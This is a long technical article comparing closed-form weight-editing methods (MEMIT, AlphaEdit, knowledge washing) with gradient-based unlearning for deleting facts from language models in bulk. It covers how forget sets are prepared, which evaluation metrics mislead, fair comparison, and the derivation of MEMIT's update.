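# Deleting facts from language models in bulk: solved weight updates compared with gradient-based unlearning

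## What is deleted, and the two ways of deleting it

Machine unlearning means removing chosen information from a model after training. A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The information it learns is spread across billions of numerical weights, so there is no separate record of a fact to erase. To delete a fact, an operator must change weights and then check whether the model's answers have changed.

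The *forget set* is the list of facts or texts to delete from the model. Researchers often write each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the triple (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak) into the sentence "James Gobbo resides in Toorak". After a successful deletion, the model should respond to the prompt "James Gobbo resides in" with a random or empty continuation, and its other behaviour should stay the same. Many methods also use a *retain set*, which is data that the model should still handle normally and that helps preserve its other behaviour during the deletion.

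### Why delete thousands of facts at once

European privacy law supplies one reason for deletion. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can request the erasure of personal data that a company processed unlawfully, and a supervisory authority can order it on its own initiative, as *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* explains. The French authority, the CNIL, holds that people's data rights apply to the AI model as well as its training data, unless the model counts as anonymous, according to National Law Review. Because such requests accumulate, the CNIL accepts that a developer may handle many of them together by retraining periodically, as PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports. Developers who responded to the British regulator, the ICO, argued that retraining to erase personal data is impractical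 or not technically feasible, and that output filters should be used instead, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. But a filter doesn't change the weights, so it gives no protection when someone runs the model without it.

Copyright and safety are also reasons to delete material. Wang and colleagues point to the lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI over its articles. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) add hazardous knowledge, such as chemical synthesis routes and cyberattack techniques, in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. The material also differs in form. A privacy request may cover only a few triples about one person, whereas a novel is running text that does not break neatly into triples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their own method.

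The cleanest way to delete unwanted data from a model is to remove it from the training set and train again. Shankar and colleagues call a method *exact unlearning* only if its result is statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained in this way, and they call all other methods *approximate*. They judge exact unlearning infeasible for large language models, where even SISA, which splits the training data into parts and keeps intermediate checkpoints, has too much overhead. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also call filtering and retraining infeasible because of the cost. Developers would also have to find the unwanted data, and Wang and colleagues doubt that people could label everything objectionable in a pretraining corpus beforehand. A developer who trains new models on a schedule can leave the forget set out of the next run, but this doesn't change the model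 already in use. The developer has two ways to change that model, weight editing and gradient-based unlearning, and both are approximate.

### From a prompt to a next-token probability

One example is the triple (Space Needle, location, Seattle) with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". A *transformer*, the network design behind most current language models, splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words ("Needle" becomes "Need" and "le"). It assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model used in much of this research, has 28 layers.

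Each layer adds two things to a token's vector. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer) works on each token's vector separately. In symbols, with $h^{l}$ for the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ for the attention output and $m^{l}$ for the MLP output:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "of", into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In an example run from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.

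An MLP consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The input matrix expands the token's vector into a longer one, and the output matrix, $W_{out}$, brings the result back to the original length. The output matrix takes in a vector called the *key* and returns one called the *value*, so $v = W_{out}k$. If every mention of the Space Needle produces nearly the same key, the matrix returns nearly the same value each time, and later layers can extract "Seattle" from it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the output matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which one matrix maps many keys to their values with as little squared error as possible. Because all the pairs share the same weights, a change that alters the value for one key also alters the values for keys pointing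 in similar directions, which is one reason to expect trouble when the list of facts to delete gets long.

In this account the lookup happens at the last token of the subject, "le". A token can't attend to later tokens, so the computation there uses "The Space Needle" but not "is in the city of". The key therefore identifies the tower but not the question. The value has to contain several properties of the tower, and attention in higher layers passes the information to the end of the prompt. This makes it awkward to delete James Gobbo's residence while keeping his profession, because the edit must change only part of a value.

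The comparison with a key-value memory comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which treats each neuron in the MLP as a memory cell, with its key in the input matrix and its value in the output matrix. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the passages that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every sampled key, such as passages about television shows. The paper also notes that MLP layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. The editing literature uses "key" and "value" for vectors that arise when the model processes a particular prompt, rather than for rows of weights.

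### How firm the memory picture is

The idea that MLP layers store facts is a working hypothesis, which Meng and colleagues based on an experiment called *causal tracing*. They ran a factual prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's vectors. In Hase and colleagues' Space Needle example, such noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored selected internal vectors to their clean state, to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs at the same token only 1.6.

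Their other argument was that editing works, since they could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing a single output matrix. Hase and colleagues greatly weakened this argument. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, and many appeared to lie outside the layers that editors usually change. Edits nevertheless reached 99% of the maximum possible effect at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. This means someone can edit to delete facts without knowing exactly where each one is, but the original association may survive elsewhere in the network and reappear when the prompt is worded differently.

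The model family matters as well. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models the early MLP layers mattered most, as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. One of their three tests did not support this, which they attribute to a weakness in the test, and the four models they report on most fully have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Still, a method developed on GPT-J may edit the wrong part of a Qwen model.

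No one can check the hypothesis directly in an ordinary model, because there is no independent record of which weights hold which fact. Boglioni and colleagues point out that using one attribution method to check another is circular, so they built test models with synthetic personal data confined to known weights. Shankar and colleagues describe knowledge as distributed and entangled across parameters, which fits poorly with the idea that each fact has a specific location. The hypothesis is good enough to guide edits, at least in GPT-type models, but it does not guarantee that an edit has removed anything.

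### Weight editing and gradient-based unlearning

*Weight editing* relies directly on the memory picture. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) to insert thousands of facts at once. MEMIT records a key for each subject and finds a value that would make the model give a new answer. It then computes a change to the output matrices of a few MLP layers (six of the 28 in GPT-J) so that they map the keys to the new values and disturb other associations as little as possible. In *MEMIT-style deletion*, the new answer is an empty one, such as the end-of-text token. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a refusal such as "I don't know", and treats unlearning as a special case of editing. *Knowledge washing*, or LaW (Wang and colleagues), adjusts MEMIT's weight change to disturb the outputs for the forget set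 as much as possible, within a limit on disturbance elsewhere. It takes its keys from the last token of the prompt, where the model has already processed the relation.

*Gradient-based unlearning* works like ordinary training. The operator runs the forget set through the model, measures how well the model reproduces it, and changes the weights in many small steps. *Gradient ascent* only makes the model worse at reproducing the forget set. *Gradient difference* adds normal training on the retain set. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) makes the unwanted answers less likely, with updates that shrink as the answers' probability falls below its level in the original model. *Refusal fine-tuning* trains the model to answer "I don't know". These methods can change any weight in the network, although some variants confine the updates to chosen layers or small add-on modules. Shankar and colleagues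 describe this family as the most widely adopted, because it fits into developers' existing training pipelines.

MEMIT uses both a closed-form solution and gradient descent. Given the keys and target values for a batch of facts, it computes the weight change by solving a least-squares problem, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows. It finds the target values by gradient descent, adjusting only a vector inside the network while the weights stay frozen. The settings listed in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allow up to 25 steps per fact, so ten thousand facts can take 250,000 steps before any weight changes. Papers often distinguish editing from gradient-based unlearning by calling it "closed-form", meaning that it solves an equation once instead of taking many gradient steps, but for MEMIT that description fits only the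 weight update.

Knowledge washing optimizes the weight change iteratively, so the label "solved" is wrong for it. Wang and colleagues explain that a closed-form solution exists in theory but requires quantities from pretraining that nobody can recover. The result of the optimization depends so heavily on the starting point that they start from MEMIT's solution.

The more useful contrast is between a bounded change to a few matrices and training on the forget set. Editing methods account for the effect on other keys when calculating the update. MEMIT weighs that effect against the new associations, and knowledge washing explicitly caps it. Gradient-based unlearning protects the rest of the model through the retain set and the size and number of steps. NPO also uses a loss whose effect weakens as the model forgets. The two approaches can overlap, since an operator can also train only a few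 matrices.

### Compute cost, retained utility and paraphrase leakage

Making a model fail on the forget set is easy, because a model in *collapse*, so damaged that it no longer produces usable text, scores as having forgotten everything. Boglioni and colleagues therefore ask not only that the answers to the original prompts change, but also that the change carry over to paraphrases, that other outputs stay similar, and that the procedure take less compute than retraining. These last three requirements correspond to the three measures that separate one method from another.

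*Compute cost* is the processor time and memory that a deletion takes. Some of it is needed only once per model, such as for the statistics on ordinary keys that MEMIT gathers from a large sample of text, and some is needed for every fact on the list. A method that uses a lot of compute per fact to delete ten facts may therefore use much less per fact to delete ten thousand.

*Retained utility* is how well the model still handles unrelated facts and general tasks after the deletion, and how fluent its output remains. Damage often appears in facts closely related to the edited one. For a model edited to output that Michael Jordan plays baseball, Meng and colleagues suggest testing which sport it gives for Kobe Bryant. They count output that repeats "baseball" over and over as a failure of fluency.

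*Paraphrase leakage* is the rate at which the model still gives a deleted fact when the question is reworded, such as "Where did James Gobbo live?" instead of "James Gobbo resides in". It measures what ordinary users can recover better than what determined attackers can, since attackers may briefly retrain the model or work on its internal vectors. Shankar and colleagues distinguish suppressing an answer from true forgetting, which leaves the model equivalent to one that never had the data, and they found no method that achieves true forgetting. A low leakage rate means that people who ask in ordinary words rarely get the fact, but the weights may still hold it.

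## Preparing the forget set and a fair comparison

Deletion requests rarely arrive in a form that a method can use. An editor such as MEMIT needs each fact as a triple, along with a prompt. The operator must mark the subject in the prompt because MEMIT reads the key at that position. A typical record holds the subject, a prompt template, the answer, some paraphrased prompts, and some "neighbourhood" prompts whose answers should stay the same. Knowledge washing has the same requirement because it starts from MEMIT's weight change.

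Training methods accept questions with answers, or plain text, instead of triples. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, left the editors out of their tests on news articles, novels and hazardous biology because editors need triples. Their own method, also called GROM, solves for a weight update as an editor does, but it can take keys from every token of a text and needs no triples. An operator could extract triples from a novel for MEMIT, but that only targets facts about the plot, and the model may still recite whole sentences.

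Editing methods are also designed for one object per subject and relation. Wang and colleagues removed conflicting entries from one of their datasets, which cut it from 21,929 facts to 20,877. In a deletion, having two objects does little harm because both lead to the same empty answer. The operator can merge them into one item, but must then test for both objects.

### Keeping only the known facts

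Unlearning can only be tested on facts the model already knows, so Wang and colleagues checked for this when preparing Wiki-Latest, their largest dataset. They extracted about 16 million triples from a Wikipedia dump and had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite one million of them as sentences containing both the subject and the answer, which yielded 332,036 valid facts. (With real personal data, using an outside company's model for this step would mean sending that company the list of facts someone wants deleted.) They then prompted each model with every fact, let it generate ten tokens, and counted the fact as known if the right answer appeared among them.

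| Dataset | Facts | Known to GPT-2 XL | Known to GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 19,086 | 1,212 (6%) | 1,951 (10%) |
| CounterFact | 20,877 | 3,680 (18%) | 5,702 (27%) |
| Wiki-Latest | 332,036 | 26,896 (8%) | 40,182 (12%) |

The filter therefore leaves 26,896 or 40,182 of the 332,036 facts to delete, depending on the model. Without it, an untouched GPT-2 XL would appear to have forgotten 92% of Wiki-Latest. The operator has to rerun the filter for each model, and it will usually keep more facts for a larger one.

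The filter makes mistakes in both directions because it tests only one wording per fact. When Wang and colleagues rephrased the CounterFact prompts, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the right answer only 46% of the time. Presumably the model also gives some facts under other wordings but not under the one in the filter. For a privacy request, it seems safer to try several wordings and keep in the forget set any fact that the model gives under at least one.

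The opposite mistake is to count a lucky guess as knowledge. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts is "Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes", with the answer "in Portuguese". A model trained on no text about him could guess this from his name, and a model could still guess it after a perfect deletion, so zero correct answers is not always the right target.

### The datasets, and where the knowledge came from

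Some test collections use facts that a model learned in pretraining. zsRE began as a question-answering dataset. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits that make a model state something false, so deletion uses only its true answers. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, together with texts for the model to unlearn. It targets whole areas of knowledge rather than a list of facts. A model that has lost all of this knowledge will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

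For other collections, researchers first add the knowledge to the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small dataset. TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, and the usual tasks are to delete 5% or 10% of the authors (200 or 400 questions). PISTOL consists of invented sales and employment contracts, with links between the parties. The sample that Li and colleagues used has 400 question-answer pairs. In MUSE News, the forget set and retain set are separate groups of BBC articles. In MUSE Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them, so it is hard to remove one without harming the other.

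Unlearning is easier to test on facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained their models on PISTOL until they answered everything correctly, so every item was a fact the models could already recall. Researchers can also train a second model without the forget set as a reference for successful deletion. Training such a reference model is too expensive for knowledge learned in pretraining.

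An actual deletion request will usually concern pretraining knowledge, which may have appeared in the training data many times in many wordings. Li and colleagues found that editors did relatively better on pretraining knowledge and training methods relatively better on fine-tuned knowledge. A ranking from TOFU or PISTOL, which test fine-tuned knowledge, may therefore not hold for someone deleting facts from Llama. Li and colleagues also tested pretraining knowledge with a small set of 217 real-world questions that comes with TOFU. But they don't report filtering it for facts the model knew, and Llama 2 scored only 0.82 on it before any deletion, so some of the facts counted as forgotten may be ones the model never knew.

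### What the forgetting scores miss

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the metrics themselves. They trained 60 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, half with the facts behind 400 TOFU questions and half without. For each metric, they calculated the chance that a model with the knowledge scores higher than a model without it, which is 0.5 for a useless metric and 1 for a perfect one.

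*ROUGE* scored 0.79, the second lowest of the twelve metrics, above only one version of answer probability. Its recall form measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the model's output. If the reference is "The author was born in Kuwait City" and the model replies "The author was born in Lisbon", five of the seven words match, so the ROUGE score is 0.71 even though the fact is wrong. In Batorski and colleagues' TOFU runs, a model that had never seen the deleted authors still had a ROUGE score of 0.39. ROUGE works better when the answers are one or two words long.

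*Answer probability*, the likelihood that the model assigns to the reference answer, scored 0.82. Unlike ROUGE, it can detect a fact that is no longer the model's top answer but still ranks highly. However, it measures only one phrasing of the answer. It was also less stable than ROUGE when Dorna and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory. The probability rose again in a number of models that had seemed to forget.

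A probability score also depends on whether it is computed for the correct answer or for the answer the model generates. Li and colleagues report a probability of 0.82 for a model that MEMIT had wrecked, although its ROUGE score was 0.02. If the model had given the correct answers that much probability, it would mostly have produced them. Their formula refers to the answer the model generates, so the 0.82 most likely measures how confidently the broken model produced nonsense.

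*Exact-match accuracy* measures only whether the right answer appears. Wang and colleagues' ten-token test, a lenient form of this measure, misses "Britain" where the reference has "the United Kingdom", an answer that begins at the eleventh token, and an answer the model ranks a close second. Wang and colleagues also report an F1 score, which penalises extra words. The unedited GPT-2 XL has an F1 of only 0.37 on the zsRE facts it gets entirely right, so a low F1 after deletion means little without the F1 before deletion.

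Dorna and colleagues got better results from two token-level metrics. *Exact memorization* is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true tokens before each one (0.90). *Extraction strength* measures how much of the end of an answer the model can complete from the beginning (0.92), and it was the best overall after they included stability under rounding and retraining. These results come from one small model and one fine-tuned dataset. For triples with short answers, exact match together with the probability of the correct answer seems a reasonable choice. For long answers, extraction strength is better than ROUGE.

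### Why a collapsed model gets full marks

All of these scores have a worse problem if they stand alone. Here are two invented models after the deletion of 1,000 known facts:

| Model | Deleted facts still given | Given when rephrased | Unrelated known facts still given | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, working | 6% | 9% | 94% | "James Gobbo resides in a large house" |
| B, collapsed | 0% | 0% | 0% | "the the the the the" |

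Model B beats model A on forgetting and on leakage, and only the last two columns reveal that it is broken.

An average of forgetting and utility can still reward a model that has lost its utility. Batorski and colleagues rank methods by such an average. On MUSE News, gradient ascent scored 46.6 and NPO 40.7, even though the gradient ascent model scored zero on both the forget set and the retain set. When they switched off the part of GROM that protects the retain set, utility on TOFU fell to 0.000 and forgetting rose to 0.988. The average was 0.494, better than the untouched model's 0.400. A harmonic mean is zero if either part is zero, so it would not have rewarded either model.

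It is simpler to remove collapsed models before comparing anything. Wang and colleagues exclude models whose *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, is too high. Their collapsed models had perplexities above ten billion, compared with about 11 for GPT-2 XL before deletion. They don't give a cutoff, which leaves borderline cases to judgement. When Dorna and colleagues tested how stable the metrics were, they dropped every model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. The operator should set any such limit before seeing the results.

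Utility scores should also be compared with those of a destroyed model and an intact one. Wang and colleagues average scores on three general tasks, one of predicting a passage's last word and two of multiple choice. A destroyed model scores zero on the first and about a quarter on the others, so its average is about 0.17, while an intact GPT-J averages 0.66. A drop to 0.40 is therefore a loss of about half of what the model could do. They also test 1,000 unrelated Wikipedia facts, but GPT-2 XL has an F1 of just 0.085 on them before any deletion, so its score has little room to fall. The known-fact filter should apply to these facts as well as to the forget set.

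### Comparing at equal forgetting

Every method has a setting that trades utility for forgetting, such as a learning rate, a number of steps or an edit strength. With GROM at strength 45, Batorski and colleagues measured forgetting of 0.866 and utility of 0.600, almost the same utility as before the edit. At strength 200, forgetting was 0.975 and utility was 0.127. If one paper reports its method at a setting like the first and another reports a competing method at a setting like the second, the difference in their results reflects the settings more than the methods.

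Methods can be compared fairly by running each at several strengths, choosing a level of forgetting (for example, 5% of known facts still given), and comparing utility there. A method that can't reach that level without collapsing has failed for a forget set of that size. Wang and colleagues give a small example with two ways of limiting the disturbance in knowledge washing. On CounterFact, both left GPT-2 XL with just under 13% of its known facts. The general-task average was 0.491 with a separate limit for each layer and 0.483 with one limit throughout. Because forgetting was equal, the two averages can be compared directly, though a difference this small could be noise. Noise is worse with small forget sets, because with 40 facts a single answer moves the score by 2.5 points.

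Choosing the level in advance also avoids arguments over how to combine scores. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight training methods by a harmonic mean of forgetting, utility and privacy. Privacy meant that an attacker could learn no more about the training data from the unlearned model than from one retrained without the forget set. Gradient difference came last in this ranking, but first when they left privacy out of the mean.

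All methods should be tuned with similar effort, but often they aren't. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials for each method. Wang and colleagues adjusted MEMIT's main setting to the model and dataset, but list only one learning rate per model for gradient ascent. They report one training epoch (one pass through the data) for the unlearning methods in their main text, but between one and five in their appendix. Li and colleagues favored the training methods instead, using those methods' best settings from the PISTOL paper while running the editors mostly at defaults. To save computation, they also estimated MEMIT's statistics on ordinary keys from 1,000 samples, compared with the 100,000 texts Wang and colleagues used. The smaller sample may have contributed to MEMIT's collapse in Li and colleagues' tests.

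A fair comparison should also include a description of the data each method used to protect the rest of the model. Li and colleagues warn that gradient difference may have an unfair advantage over editing methods because it uses a retain set. MEMIT has a similar advantage over plain gradient ascent, since its statistics on ordinary text do much the same job as a retain set and gradient ascent uses no such data. The operator should also keep the retain set separate from the utility test. Three of the nine numbers in TOFU's standard utility score come from the retain set, so a method that trains on those questions is partly tested on its own training data.

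## How to delete by computing a weight update

MEMIT, AlphaEdit, knowledge washing, GROM and ZeroUnlearn all replace a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + \Delta$. The *update* $\Delta$ should change the matrix's outputs for the keys of the forget set without changing its other outputs. The methods differ in how they choose $\Delta$. MEMIT has the simplest formula, and the other methods are easiest to understand as changes to it.

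### MEMIT's formula

Meng and colleagues start by assuming that pretraining left the output matrix as the best possible fit to a large store of old associations. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. The assumption is then that $W_0$ minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$, the sum of squared errors over all the old pairs. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

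$$W_0KK^T = VK^T.$$

For the forget set, let $K_e$ hold one key per fact and let $V_e$ hold the values that the matrix should return for those keys from now on. The new matrix should fit the old and new pairs together, so MEMIT minimises

$$\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \|(W_0+\Delta)K_e - V_e\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero again gives

$$(W_0+\Delta)(KK^T + K_eK_e^T) = VK^T + V_eK_e^T.$$

Subtracting the equation for $W_0$ removes the old values. With $R = V_e - W_0K_e$, what remains is $\Delta(KK^T + K_eK_e^T) = RK_e^T$, and therefore

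$$\Delta = RK_e^T(KK^T + K_eK_e^T)^{-1}.$$

$R$ is the *residual*, the gap between each fact's new value and the value the matrix returns now. Multiplying by $K_e^T$ ties each gap to its key, so the change takes effect when the matrix receives a similar key. The inverse scales the change down in directions that old keys use heavily. When many forget keys share a direction, it also keeps their changes from adding up to more than the full change.

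The formula doesn't depend on the starting assumption, which is doubtful because no one trains a language model by least squares on a list of keys. Minimising $\|\Delta K\|^2 + \|\Delta K_e - R\|^2$ to make the new change while altering existing outputs as little as possible gives the same $\Delta$.

The formula does need $KK^T$, and no one has a list of the old keys. However, $KK^T$ is only a summary of how strongly the keys point in each direction, so a sample is enough to estimate it. Meng and colleagues took keys from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, averaged $kk^T$ over them, and multiplied the average by a weight $\lambda$:

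$$KK^T \approx \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T].$$

The weight acts as the number of old associations that the sample stands for. Meng and colleagues set it to 15,000 for GPT-J. When they raised it, the model kept neighbouring facts and fluency better, but fewer edits succeeded and fewer carried over to rephrased prompts. The best overall balance was around 10,000. Wang and colleagues used higher values for deletion. On GPT-2 XL they chose 20,000 for zsRE and CounterFact and 100,000 for the much longer Wiki-Latest list.

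The estimate protects only text that resembles the sample. When Wang and colleagues tried MEMIT on Llama 2, its success rate never exceeded 0.75, compared with more than 0.96 on the GPT models. They list an unsuitable text sample, the wrong layers and the wrong $\lambda$ as possible reasons.

### The empty answer and the spread over layers

Each fact needs a short search for its new value. For the prompt "James Gobbo resides in", MEMIT adds a vector $\delta$ to the token vector at the end of "Gobbo", in the highest layer that it edits (layer 8 in GPT-J). It adjusts $\delta$ by gradient descent to maximize the probability of the new answer, here the end-of-text token. The search uses several copies of the prompt with random text in front, so that $\delta$ works in more than one context. Meng and colleagues cap the length of $\delta$, at three-quarters of the original vector's length in GPT-J.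 As a result, the new value may not fully suppress a strongly encoded fact.

Wang and colleagues object that this method still inserts information. Each deleted fact becomes a new association with the end-of-text token, which uses some of the model's limited capacity.

MEMIT's key identifies the subject but not the question, so the formula can't protect Gobbo's profession when the forget set contains only his residence. Whether the model retains his profession depends on which $\delta$ the search found. If the forget set contains both facts, the same key is paired with two different residuals, and least squares fits their average. This is less of a problem in deletion than in insertion, because both residuals are meant to produce the same empty answer.

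MEMIT divides the change among several layers to keep each matrix close to its original state. In GPT-J it works upwards from layer 3 to layer 8:

1. It computes the keys at layer 3 and applies the formula, with one sixth of $\delta$ as the residual for each fact.
2. The change affects everything above layer 3, so MEMIT runs the prompts again and measures how much of $\delta$ is still missing at layer 8.
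3. It assigns one fifth of the missing part to layer 4, then a quarter of what is missing after that to layer 5, and so on. Layer 8 gets all that remains.

Editing this whole range worked better in Meng and colleagues' tests than editing fewer layers, and editing late layers worked considerably worse.

### One direction worked by hand

A small example shows how the formula affects a fact and its neighbours. Let $u$ be a unit vector in key space. Suppose the old keys have total weight $c$ along $u$, so that $KK^Tu = cu$, and that $m$ forget keys all equal $u$. Before the update, the matrix returns $W_0u = v$ for each forget key, and the operator wants it to return zero.

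Every column of $R$ is then $-v$, so $RK_e^T = -m\,vu^T$. The sum $KK^T + K_eK_e^T$ multiplies $u$ by $c + m$, so its inverse divides by $c + m$. The result is

$$\Delta = -\frac{m}{c+m}\,vu^T, \qquad (W_0+\Delta)u = \frac{c}{c+m}\,v.$$

The update removes the fraction $m/(c+m)$ of the output. With $c = 100$:

| Forget keys on the direction | Removed by one layer | Removed by six layers |
|---|---|---|
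| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 50% | 77% |
| 900 | 90% | 98% |

The last column follows MEMIT's schedule for GPT-J. It assumes that the same fraction applies at each layer and that higher layers pass the change on unaltered.

Suppose a fact outside the forget set has a key with a component of 0.3 along $u$. The matrix used to return $0.3v$ for that component, and now returns $0.3v$ times $c/(c+m)$. This contribution shrinks by the same proportion as it does for the deleted facts. If the target is the end-of-text value instead of zero, the update also pushes the output for this fact towards an empty answer.

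Incomplete deletion and collateral damage therefore come from the same fraction. The fact survives when $m$ is small compared with $c$, because the old keys outweigh the request, while a large $m$ deletes the fact but also damages its neighbours. Changing $\lambda$ only reduces one problem at the expense of the other. Raising it from 20,000 to 100,000 raises $c$ from 100 to 500, and 900 forget keys then remove 64% instead of 90%.

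MEMIT can delete a single fact only because real keys don't all lie along one direction. The key for "James Gobbo" presumably has a component common to all personal names, where $c$ is huge, and another that few other texts share. If the old weight on that rare component is 0.1, one forget key removes 91% of the output there, with little effect on anything else. Deletion has few side effects as long as each fact has such a component.

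A long list uses up these components. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so they can point in at most 6,400 mutually perpendicular directions, but Wiki-Latest contains 26,896 known facts for this model. For GPT-J, the figures are 16,384 directions and 40,182 facts. With lists this long, the forget keys must overlap with one another, and they probably overlap with many other keys too.

### AlphaEdit and the supply of free directions

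MEMIT removes part of the output along every direction that the forget keys use. AlphaEdit, a method by Fang and colleagues, confines the update to certain directions, where it is unconstrained. It splits $KK^T$ into perpendicular directions, each with a weight, and keeps only those whose weight is numerically zero. These directions are the columns of a matrix $U_0$, and the *projector* $P = U_0U_0^T$ removes every component of a key outside them. For a protected key, $Pk = 0$, so an update of the form $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ leaves the output for that key unchanged, however large $\tilde\Delta$ is.

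Within the free directions, AlphaEdit solves a least-squares problem much like MEMIT's:

$$\Delta = RK_e^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_eK_e^TP + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $K_p$ holds the keys of facts from earlier batches, and $\lambda$ is now a small penalty on the size of the update. In the worked example, AlphaEdit would remove nothing and damage nothing along the direction with $c = 100$, but would remove almost everything along an empty direction.

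A fact whose key lies entirely in protected directions can't be deleted this way. If a tenth of the key's length lies in free directions, the update must be about ten times as strong there to have the same effect, so it also strongly affects any other text that uses those directions.

Each independent key that the operator protects uses up one free direction. Protecting 16,000 independent keys in GPT-J leaves 384 free directions, enough for exact changes to at most 384 independent forget keys. A sample of 100,000 texts produces many more keys than there are directions, so probably no direction is completely unused. The cut-off for "numerically zero" then has to count weakly used directions as free, which makes the guarantee only approximate. The guarantee also covers only the sample, because AlphaEdit computes the projector once, from a fixed set of keys, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point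 out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

Deleted keys also occupy free directions. After several batches, $K_p$ has weight along many of these directions, and the fraction $m/(c+m)$ applies again, with previously deleted keys in place of the old keys.

Suresh and Hariharan looked for such a limit by inserting false facts in batches of 100. After 2,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. After 5,000, the figure was 48% to 49% in all four models they tested, which is about chance. They suggest that the free directions may have filled up. But by 10,000 edits the figure was back up to 98% for GPT-J and 69% for Llama 3 8B, and it shouldn't recover with more edits if the free directions were full. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The limit may also be higher for deletion,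 because deletion edits all have the same empty answer as their target and so conflict less than edits that insert thousands of different false facts.

In Suresh and Hariharan's tests on newer models, AlphaEdit reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the token's vector, and they suspect that this breaks the link between a change in the value and a change in the vector. If they are right, MEMIT should have the same problem. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited model already gave right and wrong answers nearly equal probability in their set-up, so the test may be at fault. Before using any of these methods on a new model, an operator should check how it adds the MLP's output to the token's vector.

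### Knowledge washing

Wang and colleagues wanted to remove facts without replacing them with new answers. The facts in the forget set already belong to the old memory, so their ideal matrix is the one that would have fitted the old pairs without the forget set. Solving for it requires values from pretraining that are lost. Substituting the matrix's current outputs for them, as Wang and colleagues do at a later step, gives no update ($\Delta = 0$), because a matrix that fits all the pairs perfectly also fits any subset of them.

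They therefore changed the aim from removing the facts to disturbing them. Knowledge washing (LaW) looks for the update that solves

$$\max_\Delta \|\Delta K_e\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta.$$

$\Delta K_e$ is the change in the outputs for the forget keys, which LaW reads at the last token of the prompt ("in" for "James Gobbo resides in"). $\Delta K$ is the change for keys in general, estimated from the same kind of Wikipedia sample as in MEMIT, and $\beta$ limits it. Wang and colleagues first considered minimising $\|\Delta K\|^2 - \gamma\|\Delta K_e\|^2$ but expected the two terms to be hard to balance. In fact, this objective has no useful solution for any $\gamma$, because the best update is either zero or infinitely large.

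LaW starts from the update that MEMIT computes for end-of-text answers. Wang and colleagues measure how much that update disturbs the general keys in each layer, call the result $\beta_0$, and allow 10% more. The limit works as a dial between forgetting and general ability, as their tests on GPT-2 XL show:

| Limit | zsRE facts left | CounterFact facts left | General-task average after CounterFact |
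|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 100% | 100% | 0.511 |
| $1.05\,\beta_0$ | 0.7% | 12.7% | 0.491 |
| $1.1\,\beta_0$ | 0.5% | 10.9% | 0.488 |
| $1.2\,\beta_0$ | 0.1% | 9.7% | 0.477 |
| $1.5\,\beta_0$ | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.460 |

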